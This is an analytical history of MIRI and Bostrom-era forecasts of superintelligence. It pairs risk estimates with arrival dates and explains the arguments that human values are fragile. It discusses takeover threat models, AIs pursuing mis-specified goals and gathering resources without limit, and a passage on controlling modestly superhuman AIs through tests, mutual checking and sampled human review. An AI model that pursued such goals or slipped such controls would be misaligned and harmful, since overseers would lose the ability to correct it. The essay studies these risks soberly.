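# High AI risk estimates alongside distant arrival dates at MIRI and in Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2008 to 2016

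## What the estimates measure and who made them

Between about 2008 and 2016, a small group of researchers in California and Oxford argued that superintelligent AI, meaning machines far more capable than people at nearly everything, would probably or by default cause a catastrophe for humanity. Most of them also thought such machines were decades away. Whether it is odd to hold both views depends on what each estimate measured, and the researchers were often imprecise about that. The views look odd together if one assumes that people fear AI because they think it is close.

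### The people and their institutions

The Californians worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. In its own history, MIRI says Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, when he realized that getting such a machine to share human values would be a separate problem. The institute took its present name in January 2013. It had just sold its annual conference to Singularity University and wanted people to stop confusing the two organizations. MIRI (2013) also said the new name suited its shift "toward more technical research".

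Yudkowsky was a research fellow there. Cato Unbound's short biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists two chapters by him in the 2008 Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, including one on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk. Late in 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on how suddenly AI might outgrow human control, and MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He started the group blog LessWrong in February 2009. Much of the record of his beliefs in these years is therefore blog posts and comments, which he wrote quickly for readers who already knew the vocabulary.

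Anna Salamon had worked at MIRI since 2008, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this. She later cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. She was its executive director by 2016, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, a grant notice for a project to train 45 AI students in the thinking skills that alignment research requires.

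Carl Shulman, another research fellow, wrote on forecasting and strategy. According to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), he contributed to "Racing to the Precipice", a simple model of competition between teams building AI. By August 2016 he was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016).

Luke Muehlhauser joined MIRI as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Under him, the institute cut back public outreach and focused on mathematics. He left in June 2015 for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell, a move he announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015). His successor, Nate Soares, was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December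 2013. In *Introductions* (2015), Soares counted a dozen papers written over the previous year, six of them for the institute's technical agenda.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It began with three salaried researchers besides him, and for some years they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. By January 2011 he had an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence* (2014) to circulate at a conference. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. It closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

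MIRI and FHI were both small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budget of each at about $1 million. They also had close ties. Bostrom co-edited the 2008 volume that carried Yudkowsky's chapters, Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on catastrophic risk the same year, Bostrom served MIRI as a research advisor, and Shulman worked for both organizations. Similar estimates from several of these people are therefore much weaker evidence than similar estimates from strangers would be. These ties did not guarantee agreement, though, since Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, was an FHI research associate.

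### The terms

*Human-level AI* is AI that can do most of what a human can do. Surveys of the period call roughly the same thing "high-level machine intelligence". Forecasters rarely specified the capability they were dating, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, complained in 2016. It suggested that someone interested in jobs might ask when machines could replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, at the same cost as a human and after a year's training. Someone worried about losing control of AI might instead ask when a machine could match a 90th-percentile worker, at any cost, in a few occupations such as AI research, computer security and negotiation. Those events could easily be many years apart, so two people who agree about the future may still give different dates.

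A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. People disagreed about how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. Anyone who expected a fast takeoff, in which that step takes days, weeks or months, could use the same date for both. For everyone else, a date for human-level AI did not settle when superintelligence would arrive.

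The *median arrival date* is the year by which a forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to exist. Forecasters often spread their probability widely around that year. Someone with a median of 2050 might also give a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance that it never arrives. "Decades away" is usually shorthand for a distribution like this.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity, want. MIRI's earlier name for the goal was Friendly AI.

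*Existential catastrophe* means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Besides sudden extinction, its categories include futures in which people or their descendants survive but the things they value slowly disappear, or never reach more than a tiny fraction of what was possible. A person's stated probability of existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as their probability of extinction, and it may be much higher.

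Bostrom also described such a probability as the "best current subjective estimate" of a bad outcome. His example was the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but on Bostrom's account the test still carried an existential risk because those responsible could not be sure. A 50% estimate of AI catastrophe is likewise a degree of belief and is not based on a record of past cases.

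The 2002 paper also gives a baseline for Bostrom's own opinion. He tentatively ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and someone shutting down a simulation that we live in.

### Conditional and unconditional risk

A person who puts the risk from AI at some percentage may be answering either of two questions. *Conditional risk* is the probability of existential catastrophe given that someone builds superintelligence. *Unconditional risk* is the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by a stated date, and it also depends on whether superintelligence arrives by then. For the year 2100 the two are related like this:

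P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(arrival by 2100) × P(catastrophe given arrival)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2100, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. The unconditional risk is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. (This assumes that any catastrophe follows soon enough after arrival to fall within the century, which was the usual view among people who expected a fast takeoff.) If the researcher becomes more doubtful about the pace of AI and lowers the chance of arrival to 40%, the unconditional risk drops to 20%. If a breakthrough instead raises the chance of arrival to 90%, the unconditional risk rises to 45%. The conditional risk stays at 50% in both cases, because the researcher has not changed their mind about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

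Working backwards from an unconditional risk to a conditional one is harder, because people with very different views can give the same figure. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive and thinks it fairly safe could put the unconditional risk at 10% (100% × 10%). So could someone who doubts that it will arrive this century but expects disaster if it does (12.5% × 80%). Readers can't tell these two people apart without knowing what chance of arrival each assumed.

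A new arrival date can change the conditional risk, but it need not. The conditional risk in the formula is an average over possible arrival dates, and the danger may differ between them. Suppose the same researcher splits the 70% evenly, with 35% before 2050 and 35% between 2050 and 2100. If the conditional risk is 50% whenever superintelligence arrives, moving all the later arrivals to before 2050 leaves the total at 35%. But if a late arrival is safer because researchers have had longer to prepare, the conditional risk might be 60% before 2050 and 40% afterwards. The total is still 35% at first (0.35 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4), but moving all the later arrivals to before 2050 raises it to 42% (0.7 × 0.6). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a belief about dates can legitimately affect a belief about danger only through how much the extra years would reduce the risk.

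### The puzzle

If nearness drives fear of AI, people who expected decades of warning should have been calmer than people who expected none. That expectation is only partly justified, because a distant date lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2100 without in itself making superintelligence any safer when it comes. But thirty or fifty years is a long time to work on a technical problem, so one would still think that people who expected to have that long would give humanity better odds of solving it.

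The explanation on offer rests on three premises:

- Human values are fragile, so that a future optimized for slightly wrong values would lose almost all its worth.
- There is only one attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave nobody in a position to correct the mistake.
- Alignment stays hard however long the preparation.

Of these premises, only the claim about preparation bears directly on the arrival date. Fragile values and a single attempt make failure very harmful and success difficult, but both premises could be true even if forty years of research would be plenty. If the preparation claim is wrong, the researchers' pessimism should have changed with their timelines, whatever they believed about values.

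People who already expected disaster may also have been the most likely to take a job at an institute devoted to preventing it, whatever arrival dates they had in mind. This selection could explain why people there combined high risk estimates with distant dates, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates were right.

### "Likely", "default" and "significant"

Many of the statements from this period give no number, and the words they use instead mean different things. "Likely" ordinarily means more probable than not. "Significant" means large enough to act on, and for the end of humanity 5% would surely qualify. "Default" is the hardest to interpret because it describes what happens if nobody takes special steps to prevent it, a condition that usually goes unstated. Someone could put the risk at 90% without a serious safety effort and see an even chance that such an effort happens and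 removes the danger. Their overall estimate would be 45%, so they would consider catastrophe the default outcome but slightly less likely than not.

Readers of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) can come away with a claim quite different from the one the book makes. The publisher's summary is conditional from the start ("If machine brains surpassed human brains"), and the title of the chapter that makes the case for catastrophe is a question, "Is the default outcome doom?" In the sentence that summarizes the argument, Bostrom uses three levels of confidence, writing that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources without limit.

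The philosopher John Danaher, reviewing the chapter on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), took the title to ask whether superintelligence was "likely to create an existential risk", then reconstructed an argument concluding that it "could pose a significant existential risk". Betz outlined the book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), calling catastrophe a "plausible" default outcome of an intelligence explosion and the explosion itself "a serious possibility". A 2024 retrospective in Quillette gave the same step as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom". A reader who knew the book only from these summaries could think Bostrom had put the odds of catastrophe at one in ten or at nine in ten.

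MIRI's wording varies in the same way. Its current website describes human extinction as "the default outcome" and, a few lines later, as "a live possibility". Both can be true, but only the first sounds like a forecast. In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm wrote of an intelligence explosion "sometime in the next century" that "could be disastrous", which is compatible with nearly any probability for either event.

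In December 2011, Muehlhauser posted part of a draft on LessWrong as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog 2011). It opened by stating that humans may create human-level AI in this century. One commenter replied, "This sentence says so little", and proposed saying that many experts believe humans may do so, which also gave no probability.

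## Dates and risk figures stated by MIRI's researchers, 1999 to 2016

### Superintelligence by 2010, and the fear of nanotechnology

In his first forecasts, Yudkowsky put superintelligence about ten years away, and at that point he wanted it to come sooner. He was worried about nanotechnology, the building of machines and weapons atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, reads the essay as a prediction of human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute, on the reasoning that only an aligned superintelligence, built quickly enough, could keep nanotechnology under control.

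In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build a smarter-than-human AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010. He explained elsewhere that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range at both ends until an arrival outside it seemed unlikely. He also had a "target date" of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him $100 million a year. These early dates were therefore partly a forecast and partly a work plan. A list of futurists' predictions that the writer Kevin Kelly discussed left out this distinction and gave Yudkowsky's date simply as 2005.

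The plan lasted several years. In 2001 the institute was developing a programming language called Flare for writing its AI, and promised in the documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. In 2005 a page recruiting programmers still described a theory of AI that might let the project succeed with very few people, provided they were brilliant. By then Yudkowsky had come to see alignment as a separate problem. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happened to have the same name.

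In 2001 he had thought superintelligence was seven to nine years away. By 2013 his median arrival date was about 2035, twenty-two years away, yet he was far more afraid of it. If nearness had been driving his fear, the fear should have eased. In between, he had changed his view of what a superintelligence would do by default. This is one person's history, and he changed his mind about several things at once.

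Garfinkel collected these forecasts to persuade readers not to defer to Yudkowsky's later and much gloomier estimates. He called his examples "cherry-picked" and put the chance that he would later want to correct something in the essay at around 50%. He also drew on Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, with little computing power. Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that economic output would then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel found the arguments for this weak, and noted that progress since then had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. If Garfinkel is right, Yudkowsky tended to expect change too soon and too suddenly. That is a reason to discount his dates, and perhaps his risk estimates,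 but it does not show that he derived one from the other.

### Distributions in place of dates

Others at the institute were wary of naming a year. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that the best-known futurists each described a single storyline, even though so many things could affect the outcome that any one storyline was unlikely. They cited psychological research showing that even experts become too confident in a scenario they can easily picture.

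Their remedy was a web application called The Uncertain Future. Users entered a separate probability distribution for each of their beliefs about how long computer hardware would keep improving, how much computation modeling a brain would take, and how likely nuclear war or another major disruption was. The program combined these into a distribution over the date of human-level AI. Many users found that what they thought of as their main scenario had less than half of their total probability. Users who disagreed about the date could trace the disagreement to a particular input, such as the future of computer chips.

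On timing, Rayhawk and colleagues reported only that a number of analysts saw a "substantial chance" of human-level AI during the century. In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon themselves claimed that there was a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100. They also argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, could destroy everything people value. Neither claim gives a median arrival date or a conditional risk.

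Muehlhauser opened MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (May 2013) with forecasts from the press, including Kevin Drum's prediction in Mother Jones that AIs would be as smart as humans by 2040. Drum had extrapolated from hardware. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Muehlhauser replied that hardware trends are not enough without the software, that software progress may come in jumps, and that surveys of experts are unreliable.

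Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident either that AI would arrive within 30 years or that it would take more than 100. Anyone confident of either was "pretending to know too much". Counting from 2013, the two limits are 2043 and 2113, but he was not forecasting that AI would arrive between those years. MIRI employed one person with a median of 2035 and another with a median of 2083, and both could accept his conclusion.

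Another analysis from that year got a number out of almost no information. Its authors were Fallenstein, who by 2014 was one of MIRI's three full-time researchers, and Mennen. They asked how long it would be before there was a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent, and as AI Impacts describes it, they modelled the wait with a Pareto distribution, in which a long wait so far is evidence of a long wait to come. The field was about 60 years old. If no sign has appeared in 60 years, a Pareto distribution gives the chance that none appears for another *s* years as

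P(no sign for another *s* years) = (60 / (60 + *s*))^*a*

where *a* sets how quickly the chance falls. With *a* = 1, it reaches one half when *s* is 60, which matches their median of about 60 years. The spread is enormous, though. The same formula gives a 10% chance of a sign within 7 years and a 10% chance of none for 540 years. Their median also dates the warning sign, so human-level AI itself would come somewhat later than the 2070s.

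### Shulman's 2083 and Yudkowsky's 2035

The fullest statement of anyone's reasoning about dates comes from an argument in the LessWrong comments in early 2013. It began with futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of an intelligence explosion in 2045, which Shulman thought was much too soon. His median for human-level AI, loosely defined as AI that can do almost anything a human can, was near the end of the century, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress first. He warned that the estimate was not very stable and that he would revise it a lot after hearing from people who had studied the question and had good forecasting records.

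His case was mostly extrapolation. AI research had been going for 60 years or more, helped throughout by rapidly improving hardware. He expected hardware to improve much more slowly from then on, because chip features would shrink to the size of atoms within one or two decades. He had looked at how software was improving in games, speech, vision and navigation, and on many tasks the trends suggested that machines would take decades to match people. Even those tasks seemed to him far short of general intelligence. He asked whether the field was halfway there, even assuming it could keep up its pace. If it was, another 60 years would bring the date to the 2070s. He added that the people who expected human-level AI before mid-century were mainly in groups selected for enthusiasm about it.

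"Median doom time toward the end of the century?" Yudkowsky wrote. "That seems enormously optimistic." If he believed it, he would "breathe a huge sigh of relief" and upgrade his cryonics coverage, which pays for freezing a person after death in the hope of later revival. He would put almost all his current time and funding into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, and write much more about biological catastrophe and global warming. He might still work on Friendly AI, since he was comparatively good at it, but he would be writing mostly for his successors. He could not see ninety more years as a reasonable median, and he expected uploads, which are working copies of human brains in software, long before then.

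Shulman had given a date for human-level AI and had written nothing about doom. Yudkowsky treated it as a date for doom without comment, as if the arrival of AI and the end of the world were nearly the same event. That would put the risk of doom, if human-level AI arrives, close to 100%. But one word in a quick comment to a colleague is weak evidence of his estimate.

Shulman replied that he had not said 87 years, only that his number was closer to 87 than to the 32 implied by Kurzweil's date. That puts his date after 2072.

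Yudkowsky then tried to find where they disagreed. He imagined learning that human-level AI had arrived only in 2120, with no great catastrophe to explain the delay, and listed what he would then have to believe about the intervening century:

- Improvement in computer chips had almost stopped within 10 to 20 years of 2013.
- Academic AI research had stagnated, and the machine learning that traders used on the stock market had levelled off, stayed secret or never become general.
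- Nanotechnology researchers had been far too optimistic, and regulation had held back biotechnology for good.
- The world economy and the universities had done even worse than he expected.
- Sandberg, the FHI researcher who had studied uploading, had been wrong about nearly all of it.

That was a lot of surprises, and he asked how the two of them could resolve it.

Shulman did not find most of them surprising. Chip makers were already approaching the atomic limit, and nanotechnology could not shrink parts below it. Nanotechnology's enthusiasts also seemed to have been too optimistic so far. Populations were shrinking in rich countries, and China's would shrink faster. In his fast scenario for biotechnology, scientists develop genetic enhancement of intelligence in 10 to 20 years, and parents adopt it widely 10 years after that. The children then need another 20 years to reach their most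 productive age, so most of the benefit to research falls in the last quarter of the century. Sandberg's simulation of when uploading would become possible gave a wide curve centred around 2075, with further uncertainty about the neuroscience.

Yudkowsky later asked Shulman in person for his actual median. Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

One reader of the thread was puzzled by the disagreement, because dates seemed so central to the institute's work that its core researchers should have agreed on a probability distribution long before. The reader's word for this was "Aumannated", after the economist Robert Aumann, who proved that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates must agree. Yudkowsky wondered whether he had been out of the office that day. Someone answered that they had discussed timelines to this effect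 the year before.

Yudkowsky described the disagreement in the draft of a technical report that year, writing that his own median was "more like 2035" and Shulman's "more like 2080". He added that neither of them thought they could get the date right to within a decade, but that the gap was too large to ignore. When a reader asked how he had calculated 2035, he offered to take out the dates and say only that the two medians were 45 years apart. He wrote that trying to time the intelligence explosion was "a huge distraction", though he granted that the probability distribution was important. The reader pointed out that by Yudkowsky's own account the date affected how he divided resources between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

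I would not put much weight on either number as a prediction, given how Shulman arrived at his and how Yudkowsky defended his.

The 2083 date is an average of several unstable guesses, and Yudkowsky never published a calculation for 2035. Still, the exchange shows that two people who worked on the same arguments at the same small institute could give dates nearly half a century apart.

### What "a medium probability of success" meant

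Shulman and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the danger. In the year or so before Bostrom's book appeared, a LessWrong user asked in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* what Yudkowsky based his claim on that the institute had a medium chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky replied that nobody else seemed to be doing the work. He wrote that it is hard to add much to a rope that many people are pulling, "but this is not a well-tugged rope".

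One commenter accepted that MIRI would make progress but thought success very unlikely, because humanity had only one shot and MIRI was racing against people with the easier job of building any AI, friendly or not. The commenter also thought that if things did turn out well, there was a good chance, more than 10% and maybe 50%, that MIRI would have been valuable.

A MIRI research fellow, almost certainly Shulman (he had presented related ideas at FHI and knew the drafts of Bostrom's book), strongly disagreed with this combination of views. He argued that because people can restrain other people from crime, they should be able to restrain an AI that is not vastly smarter than them. Its designers could also alter its desires, test copies of it and read its internal states. Such AIs could then help with the safety research. If 10 to 50 humans could solve the problem in under 50 years, a few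 hundred modestly superhuman AIs running 1,200 times faster could do it in under a month. (At that speed, each AI would do a century of thinking in a month, so 100 AIs would put in 10,000 years of work, compared with at most 2,500 for the humans.) He also expected much of the AI field to turn to safety once human-level AI was visibly close.

Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong writer, doubted that the work would divide so neatly. He thought making a superintelligence safe depended on solving deep philosophical problems, and that early AIs would probably be better at technical problems than at philosophical ones. They might therefore speed up the dangerous research more than the safety research. He also argued that if the whole job took a month, humans could check very little of it. The research fellow suggested giving the AIs small tasks, such as proving a lemma in a form that a computer can verify,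 and having them check one another while people inspected a random sample. He agreed that this carried some risk, and claimed only that such considerations should lower very high estimates.

He gave no estimate, but he rejected the idea that civilization was "almost certainly doomed" without MIRI. He still thought the institute worth funding, because even a chance much smaller than 10% of preventing an existential catastrophe would justify its cost. His case counts against the suspicion that only people who already expected disaster took jobs there, since at least one research fellow joined, or at least stayed, because he thought a modest reduction in the risk was worth a great deal.

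Soares explained in 2016 that the phrase "medium probability" came from old discussions about whether to act on tiny probabilities, such as the chance of winning a lottery. Yudkowsky had contrasted those with chances like 1% or 10%, which are large enough to plan around. MIRI could therefore have a medium probability of success even if a global catastrophe was very likely.

### Risk figures from 2015 and 2016

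Muehlhauser gave the first numerical range in May 2015, shortly before he left MIRI. Tim Urban's popular introduction to superintelligence, on his blog Wait But Why, had described the people worried about it as nervous but not hopeless. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought this too mild. He wrote that many of these people were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Others were more hopeful, including one researcher he knew who saw about a 65% chance of a really good outcome and regarded the remaining 35% as more than enough reason to fund hundreds of scientists decades in advance.

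These are conditional risks, and they cover only extinction, not other existential catastrophes. Someone who put the conditional risk at 75% and the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2100 at 70% would put the unconditional risk of extinction by then at about 53%. Muehlhauser was not reporting a survey, and he did not name the people or say how many he had in mind.

The same post shows that he thought there was plenty of time. Urban had cited 2040 as experts' median date for human-level AI, but Muehlhauser preferred 2050, the figure from a survey of the most-cited AI scientists. He also wrote that it was feasible at the time to keep track of the world's leading AI researchers, but perhaps would not be in 30 to 60 years (2045 to 2075), when there would be more serious projects to build human-level AI. MIRI rarely put high risk and a distant date so close together in its writings.

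Yudkowsky's statement on the economics site Econlib in March 2016 is harder to convert into a probability, and it gives no arrival date for AI. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it was still going on two years after an AI passed a demanding Turing test, matching people at anything one can test in an hour's conversation. He would also be pretty shocked if anyone built such an AI "before the end of the world". The first remark is mainly about speed. He could have made it while expecting a good outcome, since a superintelligence that cured every disease would also end life as we know it. The second is bleaker, because it means he expected the world to end before any AI openly reached the level of an ordinary person in conversation.

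MIRI's FAQ, last updated in September 2016, is the nearest thing to an institutional forecast. It cites a survey in which 29 leading AI scientists gave a median 10% chance of human-level AI by 2023, 50% by 2048 and 90% by 2080, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Most MIRI researchers roughly agreed with the first two dates but, like Bostrom, thought that AI could well arrive significantly later than 2080. They expected AI to surpass people soon after matching them, whereas the surveyed scientists gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI.

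A month later, in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked what MIRI now thought of its chances. Soares answered that humanity as a whole had "a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars". He would not call MIRI's own odds of making the first human-level AI designs easy to align "stellar", but he was comfortable putting them above 1%. His answer about humanity already allows for whatever safety work people were going to do, and on any ordinary reading it implies a chance of failure above 50%.

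### The recalled figure of 50%

Yudkowsky, the best known of the pessimists, seems to have avoided giving a percentage in these years. The figure usually attributed to him comes from Garfinkel, who wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky recalls his credence in doom being "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s. Garfinkel does not specify whether that credence was conditional on superintelligence being built.

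The difference between conditional and unconditional risk matters less than usual here. With a median of 2035, Yudkowsky presumably thought superintelligence was very likely to arrive by 2100, so his two figures for the century would have been close. A bigger difficulty is that his writing at the time, in which he called the arrival of AI "doom time", sounded more certain of disaster than 50%. Garfinkel also noticed a mismatch, but he thought the arguments had gaps too large to justify even 50%, though Yudkowsky's public writing made them look tight and decisive. Most of them, for example, assumed a fast takeoff, which many researchers have since come to doubt.

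Either way, the recollection suggests that Yudkowsky was less certain of disaster around 2013 than he sounded, and much less certain than he became later.

### The statements side by side

| When | Who | Arrival date | Risk statement | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Extinction by default, from nanotechnology | Superintelligence not coming first |
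| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | None for AI | His own team building it |
| 2009 | Rayhawk and colleagues | "Substantial chance" this century, reported as others' view | None | Not stated |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | "Substantial chance" before 2100 | Could destroy everything people value | An uncontrolled intelligence explosion |
| Early 2010s | Yudkowsky, as reported by Garfinkel in 2022 | None | Around 50% | Not stated |
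| 2013 | Yudkowsky | Median about 2035 | None in figures | Not stated |
| 2013 | Shulman | Median 2083 | None in figures | No catastrophe halting progress |
| 2013 | Muehlhauser | Not confidently within 30 years, nor confidently beyond 100 | None | Not stated |
| 2013 | Fallenstein and Mennen | Median of about 60 years to a clear sign of AI | None | Not stated |
| May 2015 | Muehlhauser, on "many" worried people | None given for them | 65% to 85% chance of extinction; one researcher about 35% | Superintelligence being built |
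| March 2016 | Yudkowsky | None | "Pretty shocked" if life went on as before for two years | AI passing a demanding one-hour test |
| September 2016 | Most researchers at MIRI | 10% by 2023, 50% by 2048, possibly well after 2080 | None in figures | No global catastrophe halting progress |
| October 2016 | Soares | None | "Fairly low probability of success" for humanity | Not stated |

Only one row gives a risk figure published at the time, and it describes people whom Muehlhauser did not name. No row gives both a median date and a risk figure for the same named person. Pairing the two requires combining statements from different years, as with Yudkowsky's 2035 and his recalled 50%, or assuming that the researchers behind the 2016 FAQ were also among Muehlhauser's worried people, as some of them probably were.

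Most MIRI researchers' arrival dates in 2016 can fairly be described as mid-century. Yudkowsky's median in 2013 was barely two decades away and Shulman's was seven decades away, so the description fits neither of them, even though their medians average to 2059.

Of these two, the one who expected AI sooner was also more pessimistic, as one would predict if expecting AI soon made people more pessimistic. But two people are far too few to show a pattern, and most of Shulman's reasons for doubting near-certain doom concerned how well people could control moderately superhuman AI, whenever it came.

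## The argument that human values are fragile, 2008 to 2011

Yudkowsky grew more afraid of superintelligence after 2001, even though he had come to expect it to arrive later. Much of that fear rested on his view that human values have many parts, and that a powerful machine that pursued nearly all of them but missed one could leave a future with almost nothing good in it. He argued this in a book chapter that he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, in a blog post in January 2009, and in a conference paper in 2011.

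### How a machine could end up with the wrong goals

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) treated an AI as an "optimization process", a system that reliably hits small targets in a huge space of possibilities. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you know you will end up at the airport. Likewise, someone who knew a superintelligence's goal could predict roughly how things would turn out without being able to follow any of its plans.

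A highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. People overlook this because every highly intelligent being they have met was human. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in the draft that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Greater intelligence would not correct a bad goal either, because an AI that could rewrite its own goals would judge any change by the goals it already had. Similarly, Yudkowsky would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

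Yudkowsky distinguished two ways of getting the goal wrong, though he thought the border between them was thin. In a *philosophical failure*, the programmers try to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. His example was sincere communists who program an AI to bring about communism because they believe it will make people happy. If they are mistaken, an AI with the goal of making people happy could discover this and try something else, but their AI would keep pursuing communism because that is its goal.

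In a *technical failure*, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army training a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Army's tests, it did no better than chance. All the tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, but he thought the problem was real.

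Yudkowsky saw the same danger in a proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, which he also criticized in his blog post *Magical Categories*. Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by doing things people liked, so it would seem to work as intended. Once it could build things molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

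In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth, and of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns from rewards, with one type of neural network. He added in correspondence that any serious version of his plan could tell a smiley face from a human one, since people do so easily. Yudkowsky answered that greater intelligence would only make a system better at satisfying the criterion it already had. He argued that even a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photos, could have learned to detect clouds.

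### What happens when one value is missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals and metamorals (the standards people use when they revise their morals) "will contain almost nothing of worth". He therefore denied that a goal could be wrong and still be mostly good. He offered some thought experiments in the post but did not try to prove the claim. He wrote that it relied on about 75% of his posts for the blog Overcoming Bias, and that a summary would take more than a day.

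The best-known example concerns boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but no aversion to repetition, would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time with all the matter it could reach. A small difference in value is enough to produce this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best experience scores 100 and every other scores 99 or less. To this mind, a million replays of the best one are worth 100 million and a million different experiences are worth about 99 million at most, so it picks the replays. Most people would find the varied future far better, because for them each replay is worth less than the last.

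Such a mind would still explore at first, since it has to find the best experience before it can repeat it. Yudkowsky argued that most possible optimizers would explore only while exploring was useful, whereas people want novelty for its own sake. One reader of his 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, doubted that this would make the future dull, arguing that any optimizer would need a very long time to work out how to expand through a galaxy. This work would delay the repetition but not prevent it, and an AI doing interstellar engineering might not produce anything people value in the meantime.

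Two more examples in the 2009 post each leave out a different human value. One mind might want the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or whether the friend existed. Another might value everything people value except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure that the second case was possible.

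He thought that losing certain single values would ruin everything ("more than one possible 'single blow' will do so"), but not that losing any value would. This is a weaker claim than the post's title suggests. It leaves open which values are critical and how many there are, and designers would need to know both to judge whether an approximation of human values is close enough.

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that it was parochial to want the future to suit human tastes. He replied that he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but that this wish was itself a human value, and most possible minds would not share it. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would fill the universe with paperclips, not strange beings.

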